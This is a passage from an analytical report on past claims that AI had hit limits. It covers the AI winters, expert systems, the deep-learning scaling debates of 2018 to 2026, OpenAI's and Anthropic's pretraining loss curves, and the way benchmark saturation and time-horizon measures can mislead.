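According to the overview in the report's online edition, British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. The next major programme grew out of a review in 1982. American funding also fell in the 1970s, but for different reasons. In 1969 Congress had barred the Defense Department from paying for research without a direct military purpose, and the department's research agency was unhappy with its speech recognition projects.

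### The 1984 warning and the end of the expert-system boom

Funding returned with expert systems, programs that apply many if-then rules collected from specialists. Lighthill had thought this kind of program the most promising. The computer maker Digital Equipment used one to check that customers' orders contained all the right parts, and reported savings of tens of millions of dollars a year. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project to build computers for AI, and the US Defense Department started its Strategic Computing programme the following year.

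In August 1984 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a panel on "the dark ages of AI" at its annual meeting. The speakers, who had no commission and no new data, were worried about what investors and the public now expected. Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which both government programmes failed within five years, the new companies closed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people called this an "AI winter", by analogy with nuclear winter.

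McDermott added that he did not think it very likely, but he asked his colleagues to prevent it by promising less. Minsky and Roger Schank, another panelist, were more pessimistic and warned businesses that disappointment would follow.

Much of the worst case came true. The market for specialized AI computers collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations became as good and much cheaper. New managers at the Defense Department's research agency cut AI spending at about the same time. Japan ended the Fifth Generation project in 1992 without reaching its main goals. Expert systems survived in some companies, but they failed on cases their developers hadn't foreseen, and each new rule could interfere with existing ones.

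### Programs that learn from examples

Backpropagation, a way of training networks with several layers, became well known after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in 1986 that it worked. They replaced the perceptron's sudden threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve, so that a small change in any weight slightly changes the output. The program can then use calculus to work out each weight's share of the error, from the last layer back to the first, and adjust every weight to reduce the error. Networks trained this way learned exclusive-or, and by 1989 a group at Bell Laboratories had trained one to read handwritten postcodes. In an expanded edition of *Perceptrons* in 1988, Minsky and Papert still doubted that the method would work on much larger problems.

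It took a long time to show that it would. In 2012 Hinton and two students used two graphics processors to train a network by backpropagation on 1.2 million labelled photographs, and entered it in an annual contest to name the objects in pictures. Its five best guesses omitted the correct name for 15% of the pictures, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

Translation changed in a similar way. Around 1990, an IBM group published results from a system that had no grammatical rules and learned from large collections of translated text (Hutchins, 2014, *The history of machine translation in a nutshell*). Such statistical methods dominated research after 2000. In 2016, Google began replacing its statistical system with a neural network, which it said cut errors by an average of 60% on several major language pairs.

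### Scoring the claims

| Claim | Prediction | After five years | After twenty years | Today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Chess programs will improve little | Failed | Failed | Computers beat every human player |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Digital computers cannot handle everyday language or varied patterns | Held | Held | They do both well |
| ALPAC, 1966 | No prospect of useful translation without editing | Held | Held | Unedited translation is in everyday use |
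| Minsky and Papert, 1969 | Theorems about one adjustable layer | Held | Held | Still true |
| Minsky and Papert, 1969 | Adding adjustable layers will not help | Held | Failed | Nearly all leading AI systems have many layers |
| Lighthill, 1973 | No general-purpose program before 2000 | Held | Held | Such programs exist, but they came after 2000 |
| Lighthill, 1973 | Reading handwriting is out of reach | Held | Failed for digits | Computers read most handwriting |
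| AAAI warning, 1984 | The boom will end in disappointment | Held | Held for the component only | Investment is far above its 1980s level |

Forecasters on both sides were wrong about chess. IBM's Deep Blue became the first computer to beat the world champion in a match in 1997, thirty years later than Simon had predicted. It examined about 200 million positions a second and won largely by the step-by-step calculation that Dreyfus had thought could not go far.

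His claim about language and patterns is harder to judge. Programs built from hand-written rules did stall, and the neural networks that overtook them learn from examples and use context, which is roughly what he said was missing. On that reading, his claim held only for hand-written rules. But neural networks run on digital computers, and he had written that machines with this kind of flexibility "could not be digital computers".

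Whether ALPAC's claim held after twenty years depends on what "useful" means. The Air Force had installed a translation system called Systran by 1970, and some readers were happy with rough output. By 1986, a Canadian system had been translating weather reports for ten years. But neither system could translate general text into good English or French without an editor, so the claim still held in the sense the committee intended. Neither ALPAC nor Lighthill claimed to predict as far ahead as the present.

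The 1984 warning was more about money than technology. Its verdict is "component" because expert systems declined while speech recognition, translation and chess programs kept improving by other methods.

### Did the money leave because of the verdicts?

Some disk makers stopped improving a component because they believed it was near its limit, and public funders could have stopped funding AI for the same reason.

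Neural networks are the best case for this. Seppo Linnainmaa published the main calculation behind backpropagation in 1970, and Paul Werbos proposed using it for neural networks in his 1974 thesis, but few people noticed. A larger and better-funded group of researchers might well have adopted backpropagation before 1986.

But an earlier start would probably not have brought the results of 2012 forward by much. Researchers had backpropagation for 26 years before a network trained with it won the photograph contest, because they had to wait for large collections of digital pictures and faster chips. The number of transistors on a chip rose roughly 400,000-fold between 1971 and 2014. Papert's 1968 question about what a million times more capacity would do turned out to be a better guide than his and Minsky's judgment about layers.

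Translation research provides a rough test of how much ALPAC's verdict held back progress, because the cuts did not happen everywhere. Research continued in Canada, France and Germany, and large European and Japanese projects followed in the 1980s. This work produced systems that people used, but only for narrow subjects, for rough reading or with human editors. That suggests the verdict was not the main obstacle, since researchers in those countries should otherwise have got much further than the Americans.

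Lighthill's report affected mainly Britain, yet nobody elsewhere had built a general-purpose program by 1993. Japan's Fifth Generation project had ample money and still fell short of its goals. Funding cuts therefore probably set back neural-network research by some years and British AI by almost a decade, but the methods and computers of the time would have held the field back anyway.

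## Deep learning: claims that scaling had stopped working, 2018 to 2026

After Hinton and his students won the photograph contest in 2012, researchers trained larger and larger neural networks on more and more data. This approach is called deep learning because the networks have many layers, and critics have been announcing its limits since at least 2017. For years outsiders could check these claims only against test scores and their own impressions of new models. In November 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published a measure of its models' progress going back to 2022. The measure fits some of the claims quite well up to the end of 2025, but not after that.

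### Why diminishing returns are built in

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigns to "chocolate", then does the same for every token in a text the model has not trained on. The pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 37% would have a loss of 0.99, and at 50% the loss would be 0.69.

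In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, reported a regular pattern in these losses, which they called a scaling law:

loss = constant × compute^(−0.05)

The pattern held while compute, the number of calculations used in training, varied by a factor of more than a million. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a fall of about 11%. The table starts from an arbitrary loss of 2.

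| Compute | Loss | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | |
| 10 | 1.78 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 1.59 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 1.42 | 0.17 |

Each row uses ten times as much compute as the one above and reduces the loss by a little less. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Someone who says that scaling brings diminishing returns is therefore restating the scaling law, which was as true in 2020 as it is now. To prove that scaling had stopped working, a critic would have to show that the loss no longer fell as the formula predicts, or that a lower loss no longer made models more useful.

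The scaling law looks less severe when loss is plotted against time rather than compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train the leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, the loss should fall by 7% or 8% every year. This is steady exponential progress, but it depends on a rapidly growing budget, much as it did with transistors.

The formula also lacks a floor, which it needs because nobody can predict text without error. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, fitted a formula with a floor and two further terms, one that shrinks as the model grows and one that shrinks as the training text grows. They found that the best way to use more compute was to increase model size and training text in equal proportion, so ten times the compute calls for about three times as much text. Much of the later worry about data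 starts from this result.

Weights & Biases, which sells software for training models, described how the team behind OpenAI's GPT-4.5 thinks of pretraining as compression. A model can only predict unseen text better by finding more of the structure behind it, so even a slightly lower loss may bring a large change in what the model can do.

### Marcus and the wall, 2018 and 2022

The most persistent critic has been Gary Marcus, a psychologist who taught at New York University. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, published in January 2018, he wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". He listed ten problems, among them its need for large amounts of data and its poor performance on cases unlike its training data, and recommended combining it with the symbolic methods of earlier AI. He also cited François Chollet, then at Google, who had written a month earlier that deep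 learning had "entered diminishing returns territory" in vision and speech.

Neither man named a measure or a ceiling. Five months later OpenAI released the first of its GPT models.

Marcus returned to the subject in March 2022 with an essay in *Nautilus*, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, this time addressing the scaling laws directly. He pointed out that they were observations, like Moore's law, and might not hold forever, and he wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, offered no counterargument when he replied the next month, asking on Twitter for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". GPT-4 appeared in March 2023 and was plainly better than any earlier model.

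The essay also made a better point, that the quantities known to improve with scale, such as next-word prediction, might not capture comprehension. He feared that loss would improve without a matching gain in ability. The two did diverge later, but it was ability that rose while loss stood still.

### The reports of November 2024

On 9 November 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next big model, known internally as Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some employees doubted that Orion was reliably better at coding. Marcus responded the same day with a piece on large language models (LLMs) headlined "CONFIRMED: LLMs have indeed reached a point of diminishing returns". Within a week Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

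Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students who had entered the 2012 contest with Hinton and later a founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He said the 2010s had been the age of scaling and researchers were now "back in the age of wonder and discovery".

Altman answered on 14 November that "there is no wall". A week later Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips for pretraining, told investors that the scaling of pretraining was intact. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, also rejected the idea of a wall but conceded in December that "the low-hanging fruit is gone" and that progress would get harder.

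Sutskever explained his view at a conference in Vancouver that December. He said that pretraining "as we know it will unquestionably end" because computers keep getting better while the supply of text does not grow, and "we have but one internet". A year later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said that AI was returning to an age of research. He doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. When people took this to mean that progress was over, he wrote that scaling the current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing.

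OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It charged 15 times as much for input as for GPT-4o, its standard model, and few customers thought GPT-4.5 was worth the extra money. In his undated notes *GPT-4.5*, the supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood called the model "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws".

OpenAI's later figures suggest that scaling still worked for GPT-4.5. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4.5 had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, a model from 2026, in a period when OpenAI's pretraining otherwise hardly improved. The press was right that GPT-4.5 was a disappointing product, but the bigger model did predict text better, roughly as a scaling law would imply.

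### GPT-5, August 2025

*Introducing GPT‑5* (OpenAI, 2025) described the model as "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models", but many users didn't notice a leap. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", and the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in *The New Yorker*, "What if A.I. doesn't get much better than this?"

At the end of 2023, Marcus predicted that 2024 would bring several models about as good as GPT-4 and no massive advance. His prediction was reasonably accurate for most of the year.

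In response to disappointment with GPT-5, Epoch AI compared it with GPT-4 on the tests that mattered in 2025, and GPT-4 with GPT-3 on the tests that had mattered in 2023. It found large improvements in both cases. But users in August 2025 were comparing GPT-5 with o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier, so they saw only the last part of the improvement over GPT-4.

A stronger reason not to treat GPT-5 as a failure of scaling is that OpenAI used less compute to train it than to train GPT-4.5, according to an estimate Epoch AI made at the time.

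### Thirteen models and one kink

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's loss figures. His main aim in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) was to get AI companies to adopt loss as a common measure, so that they could agree on how fast to go, rather than to settle the argument about plateaus. He admitted that the figures would help competitors.

The loss figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of OpenAI's internal code, which the company had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main ones. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI has since got below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

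METR, a research group that tests AI models, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The fit excludes the newest model, which OpenAI was still using only internally. The ratio is uncertain because the second line is based on less than a year of models. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

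In the first line, the loss falls by 0.022 a year. At that rate it would fall by about 0.07 in a little over three years, which is no more than it fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. Almost all the progress in that period therefore came at the start. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had nearly the same loss. The annual fall is also only about 2.4%, compared with the 7% or 8% that the scaling law implies for a company that increases its compute as fast as the industry did.

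When Marcus, Sutskever and the reporters were saying that pretraining had levelled off, OpenAI's pretraining had in fact done so, with the expensive exception of GPT-4.5. Altman's claim that "there is no wall" turned out to be right, but OpenAI's loss curve would have been poor evidence for it at the time.

Raschka draws the opposite lesson from the same data. He had insisted throughout 2025 that pretraining was not plateauing and was merely boring, and he takes the figures as confirmation. They do confirm his claim for 2026, but they confirm it for the previous three years only if OpenAI wasn't seriously trying. The chart can't show whether it was, because the horizontal axis gives dates. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute, which would show whether OpenAI had used more compute without getting better results, contradicting the scaling law, or had not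 used more.

### Reasoning training

OpenAI's models improved greatly while their loss stayed the same. The main cause was reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which a model attempts mathematics, programming and other problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes out its working, often at great length, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI released the first widely available model of this kind, o1-preview, in September 2024.

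The clearest case compares GPT-4o with o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives GPT-4o a score of 127 and o3 a score of 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, although the two models had about the same loss. The leading models have lately gained about 17 points a year on the index, so the 22-point difference is more than a year of progress at that rate.

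The losses are similar because a company can put the same pretrained model through several rounds of further training and sell each result under a new name. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* tries to reconstruct which of OpenAI's products share a base, and concludes that most of them are modifications of one another. Anyone who counted each new name as a new attempt at scaling therefore counted the same pretraining several times.

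Two other pieces of evidence suggest that the effect is general. Epoch AI examined four measures of capability and found that progress on three of them sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI also warns that several things changed within a few months, including how long models were allowed to work on an answer. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) attributes most of the improvement to this extra computation during use, which models learned to exploit through reasoning training.

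In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how fast downloadable models improve when their loss doesn't fall. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, measured the loss of the base model behind each, and fitted a line that predicted capability from the loss and the release date. With the loss held constant, capability still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period, so capability at constant loss rose about half as fast as capability overall (the 95% range is 35% to 75%). He cautions that this may not apply to models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

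Reasoning training is a new source of progress, of the kind that has kept forecasts in other fields accurate after an older source stalled. Chip designers, for example, added extra cores when clock speeds stopped rising. Clock speeds never started rising again, however, whereas gains from the earlier kind of scaling in deep learning did resume.

### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

Researchers have offered four explanations for the break, and they have different implications for anyone wondering how long it will last.

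The dullest explanation is that OpenAI had put off scaling. The pseudonymous writer gw proposed this in *gw's Shortform* (2026) as the default hypothesis against which to judge others. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, as people in the industry widely believed at the time. It then solved its problems and, in about March 2026, finished a model called Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research arriving at once. By then OpenAI had far more computing power than it had been using for pretraining, so it could follow Spud with several larger models in quick succession.

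The scaling law allows a rough check of whether this is enough. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 with an exponent of 0.05 takes about 37 times as much compute, or an equivalent gain in efficiency. Two years of growth at the industry's usual rate would supply a factor of 16 to 25. Better methods would supply perhaps another 3.5, by an estimate discussed below, for a total of between 55 and 90. Postponed scaling is therefore big enough to explain the whole drop without anything unusual happening. (The check is very rough. The exponent comes from older models and ordinary web text, and the formula ignores the floor. With a floor, the same drop would need more compute.)

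A second possibility is that OpenAI discovered much better methods. Outsiders can't rule this out, and it overlaps with the first, since Brockman's two years of research presumably produced some improvements in method. But according to overfeed.news, Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, which suggests he doesn't think one has just happened.

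The third explanation, the one that alarms people, is that AI now does much of the work of AI research, so the break might be the start of a process in which each model speeds up the development of the next. METR estimated in November 2026 that research at Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI assistance. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, adds that METR thought the true figure might be anywhere from a 30% speed-up to a tripling.

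This probably contributed, but it fits the timing badly. OpenAI must have done much of the research behind a model finished in March 2026 during 2024 and 2025, when AI assistants were far weaker. A twofold speed-up is also too small to produce a sevenfold one on its own. Even the doubling at Anthropic may have another cause. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and nobody credits AI assistants with OpenAI's speed-up, so Anthropic's may simply come from Anthropic adopting reasoning training later.

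Finally, the break could be an artefact of the measurement, as Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, has suggested. The test consists of code, and companies have been putting more code into their training data, so recent models might have improved at code more than at language in general. Ivanov's results count against this. He measured losses on code, web pages and a miscellaneous collection, and models that did well on one generally did well on the others. But he tested downloadable models, and OpenAI's test comes from its own files, so his results may not apply there.

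OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so if each new token covered 5% more text, a model as good as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. The change came in 2024, so it can't have caused a drop in 2026, but it could have hidden real improvement during the flat years. That would make the stall look worse and the break look sharper than they were.

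OpenAI also acknowledged that the test set is small. That makes each score less certain, but every model was tested on the same text, so an unusually easy or hard sample would shift all the scores similarly. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and a fall of more than 0.1 across successive models is hard to attribute to noise.

### Anthropic's curve

The best evidence about the flat years comes from a competitor, Anthropic, which published its own loss curve on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, also described the scaling law in 2020.

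According to Techkoll's summary of METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less distinct than OpenAI's, partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's had kept falling. The two companies used different texts, so readers can compare only the shapes of the curves, not their levels.

The shapes of the loss curves suggest that the stall was specific to OpenAI. If pretraining itself had reached a limit in 2023, Anthropic's loss should have flattened too. The disk makers of the 1980s are a close parallel, because ferrite heads stopped improving at IBM years before they did at Fujitsu and Hitachi. Here too, low expectations may have contributed to the stall. OpenAI turned to reasoning models at about the time its employees were growing doubtful about Orion, and a company that expects little from larger pretraining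 runs has good reason not to pay for them.

Anthropic's curve is also evidence against AI assistance as the main explanation for 2026. METR's strong evidence of AI-assisted research comes from Anthropic, but OpenAI's curve has the sharper break. Postponed scaling would produce that pattern, because OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had fallen behind its trend and had more catching up to do.

Kaplan warns against reading too much into loss. According to Techkoll, he wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning had brought big gains in capability with almost no change in loss. METR's capability index and Epoch AI's show no break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. In a research note of 5 December, METR staff hypothesized that models also differ in how well they use a long answer, so a company can improve in one respect without improving in the other.

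### Is the text running out?

Sutskever's argument in Vancouver was about supply, like Hubbert's, and didn't depend on loss curves. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that people had written roughly 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that AI companies would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. In a 2022 version of the study, they had expected high-quality text to run out by 2026.

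How much this matters depends on how much of the progress came from data. To test this, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, collected one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two. Models needed 12 times less compute to reach a given score with the 2025 text than with the 2019 text, and 3.7 times less with the newer recipe than with the older one. The two gains were mostly independent, which implies a combined gain of about 44 times, or a little under a doubling of efficiency every year.

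The 2019 training text consisted of about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Later collections draw on the whole web, and their makers train programs to select the pages most useful for training a model.

Patel and Han acknowledge that their experiment has limits. Their largest models used a tiny fraction of the compute that goes into a commercial one, and small models benefit most from careful selection because they have little capacity. Patel and Han measured success by ten fairly easy tests. They also think the newer recipes had a benefit that their figures don't measure, which was making it possible to train very large models without the process breaking down.

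If better data did drive most of the gains, a data shortage would seriously hamper pretraining. Companies can train models on the same text several times, but results get worse after dozens of passes. They can also have models write new text. Patel and Han did not test how well that works. They say that pretraining's main source of progress will stall if it works badly, but that they have no particular reason to expect this.

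The most authoritative recent statement of the argument came from Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which began in 2014 and asks a panel of experts for an assessment every five years. The 2026 panel had 12 members and was chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, reports that the panel concluded that "the scaling paradigm is running into data and compute constraints" and that the frontier was shifting towards reasoning. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, the panel's reasons were that new high-quality text is scarce and that computing for the largest models costs too much. The panel expects smarter algorithms and smaller models to take over.

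The panel published its report on 10 November 2026. Twelve days later, OpenAI disclosed that the past year had been its best on record for pretraining. The panel's members presumably hadn't seen those figures, and they had predicted that their report "will be out of date by the time you read it".

The loss curve shows that shortages of data and money had not yet slowed OpenAI by the autumn of 2026, although many readers will have taken the warning to mean they would. But one good year doesn't refute the warning, because a company can use up the last of a resource very quickly. American oil production was at its highest just before it began to fall.

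Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) had concluded in the spring that AI capability was not plateauing. This doesn't contradict the institute's later report, because the AI Index is about what models can do and the later report is about one way of improving them.

### Two sets of verdicts

Only the 2018 claim is old enough for a five-year score, and it had failed by 2023. The table gives every claim two scores, based on evidence up to early December 2026. The pretraining score depends on the loss curves, and the score for AI as a whole depends on whether models kept getting better at their tasks by any means.

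| Claim | Prediction | Pretraining | AI as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, January 2018 | Deep learning may be approaching a wall | Failed | Failed |
| Marcus, March 2022 | Scaling may already be near its limits | Failed | Failed |
| Marcus, November 2024 | Language models have reached diminishing returns | Failed, after about 15 months | Failed |
| Sutskever, November 2024 | Gains from scaling pretraining have levelled off | Failed, after about 15 months | Not claimed |
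| Sutskever, December 2024 | Pretraining as we know it will end | Open | Not claimed |
| Critics of GPT-5, August 2025 | AI may not get much better | Failed | Failed |
| AI100, November 2026 | Scaling is running into limits on data and compute | Open | Not claimed |

The verdicts on pretraining depend heavily on the date. At the end of 2025, a scorer with OpenAI's figures would have marked both claims of November 2024 "held for the component only", because pretraining at the best-known company had barely advanced in almost three years while its products improved by other means. Two or three months later, the scorer would have had to change that verdict. Marcus could also object that "diminishing returns" is literally true, since it follows from the scaling law, but it was already true in 2020, and he claimed in his headline that something had changed.

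The verdicts on AI as a whole are much less sensitive. The capability indexes show no pause in 2024 or 2025, and if anything progress sped up. By November 2026, METR's main complaint was that models were becoming hard to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Marcus's older prediction, that deep learning would need other techniques alongside it to match human intelligence, is a separate claim and remains open. Today's models write and run ordinary programs to check their work, which he can count in his favour, although they learned to do so through more deep learning.

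## Benchmarks, fitted curves and prices as signs of an AI plateau

Before OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss curves, people arguing over whether AI had plateaued relied on test scores, curves fitted to those scores, and the price of using a model. Test scores can level off while models keep improving, and prices can fall even when the best models aren't improving.

### Why test scores flatten

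A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Suppose the ability of the best model rises by exactly one unit a year, and its score follows the logistic function:

score = 100% ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

The table shows how the same models would do on an easy test (difficulty 3) and a hard test (difficulty 7).

| Year | Ability | Easy test | Gain | Hard test | Gain |
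|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 26.9% | | 0.7% | |
| 2 | 3 | 50.0% | 23.1 | 1.8% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 4 | 73.1% | 23.1 | 4.7% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 5 | 88.1% | 15.0 | 11.9% | 7.2 |
| 5 | 6 | 95.3% | 7.2 | 26.9% | 15.0 |
| 6 | 7 | 98.2% | 2.9 | 50.0% | 23.1 |
| 7 | 8 | 99.3% | 1.1 | 73.1% | 23.1 |

Someone who follows the easy test sees the yearly gain shrink from 23 points to 1 and may well announce a plateau, while someone who follows the hard test sees progress speed up over the same years. Both are wrong, because ability rose by the same amount every year.

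A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, reached saturation in 14 months. The best score was about 5% when the tier was launched in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Later models can improve on that score by at most 2.4 points, however much more capable they are.

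Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many disciplines, can still rise somewhat. Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% when they introduced it in January 2025, and Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The scores aren't quite comparable, because the newer model used tools. The exam also excluded questions that models could answer at the time, so the first scores were low by design.

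Scores on a test can also level off well below 100% if its answer key contains mistakes. FutureHouse, a research organization, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicts the official answers to about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology questions. The makers have since released a refined set of 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on that set in October 2026, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

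### An index without a cap

Epoch AI avoids the cap by combining many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which assigns each model an ability and each test a difficulty, using the values that best reproduce all the known scores.

For example, the year-4 model in the table scored 88.1% on the easy test and 11.9% on the hard one, which puts the tests four units apart under the logistic function. A statistician who knows this gap can place a later model on the scale by its hard-test score alone, even though the easy test is no longer informative. The scale has no upper limit as long as someone keeps adding harder tests before the old ones saturate.

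However, a point on the index has no everyday meaning, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. This matters when people argue about the index's slope. Epoch AI found that the best score rose almost twice as fast after about April 2024 as before, and in 2026 people began to argue over a further change.

The dispute concerns Anthropic's own version of the index, which is part of the evidence for METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the slope is about 1.9 times what it was when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. He concedes that the public models alone could instead be read as showing a single jump when the company introduced its larger Mythos models, with no change of slope before or after. In the forum post *dprkay's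 Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph several ways and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well.

A lasting increase in the rate of progress would produce a much larger gain than a one-off jump. The steeper line rises by 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If the steeper trend continues, the gain over two years will be 58 points, whereas a one-off jump of, say, 8 points followed by the old rate would give 38. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't determine which explanation is right.

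In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) raises the more basic objection that nobody has shown that one point on any AI scale always represents the same amount of improvement. One degree Celsius, by contrast, is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer. If the size of a point varies along the scale, a curve's slope may change even when the rate of improvement doesn't. Lewis applies this objection equally to claims of exponential growth and claims of a plateau.

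A high rank on the index doesn't guarantee useful work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index.

A score that flattens near 100% is not evidence of a plateau. If no new model did better on any hard, unsaturated test for a year, that would be good evidence of one, at least for the skills those tests cover. Test scores can't show whether a steady rise means steady progress, or how much of the improvement carries over to ordinary work.

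### Measuring ability in minutes

METR's time horizon is an attempt to measure AI ability on a meaningful scale, the time that tasks take people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues paid skilled people to do software tasks and timed them. For each AI model, they then fitted a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of completing a task from how long the task takes people. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50%.

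The time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. It is also an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

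Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, according to the 2025 paper. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's revised data from early 2026, estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending and could no longer expand so quickly.

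A time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but METR estimates it from a finite set of tasks. The set it introduced in January 2026 had 228 tasks, only 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR soon warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, was about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). This task set was saturating too, but the result was a wide margin of error instead of a flat line.

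### An S-curve that turned in June 2025

METR fits an exponential to these horizons. It rejects the logistic curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing and because small changes in early data can greatly change the fitted ceiling. Ge, Bastani and Bastani disagreed in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint dated 9 February 2026. They fitted an S-curve to the 15 models that were the best of their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The fit placed the turning point at 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth had already begun to slow.

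They also built a two-part model based on an idea about why progress had looked exponential:

horizon = constant × base ability × (1 + constant × reasoning ability)

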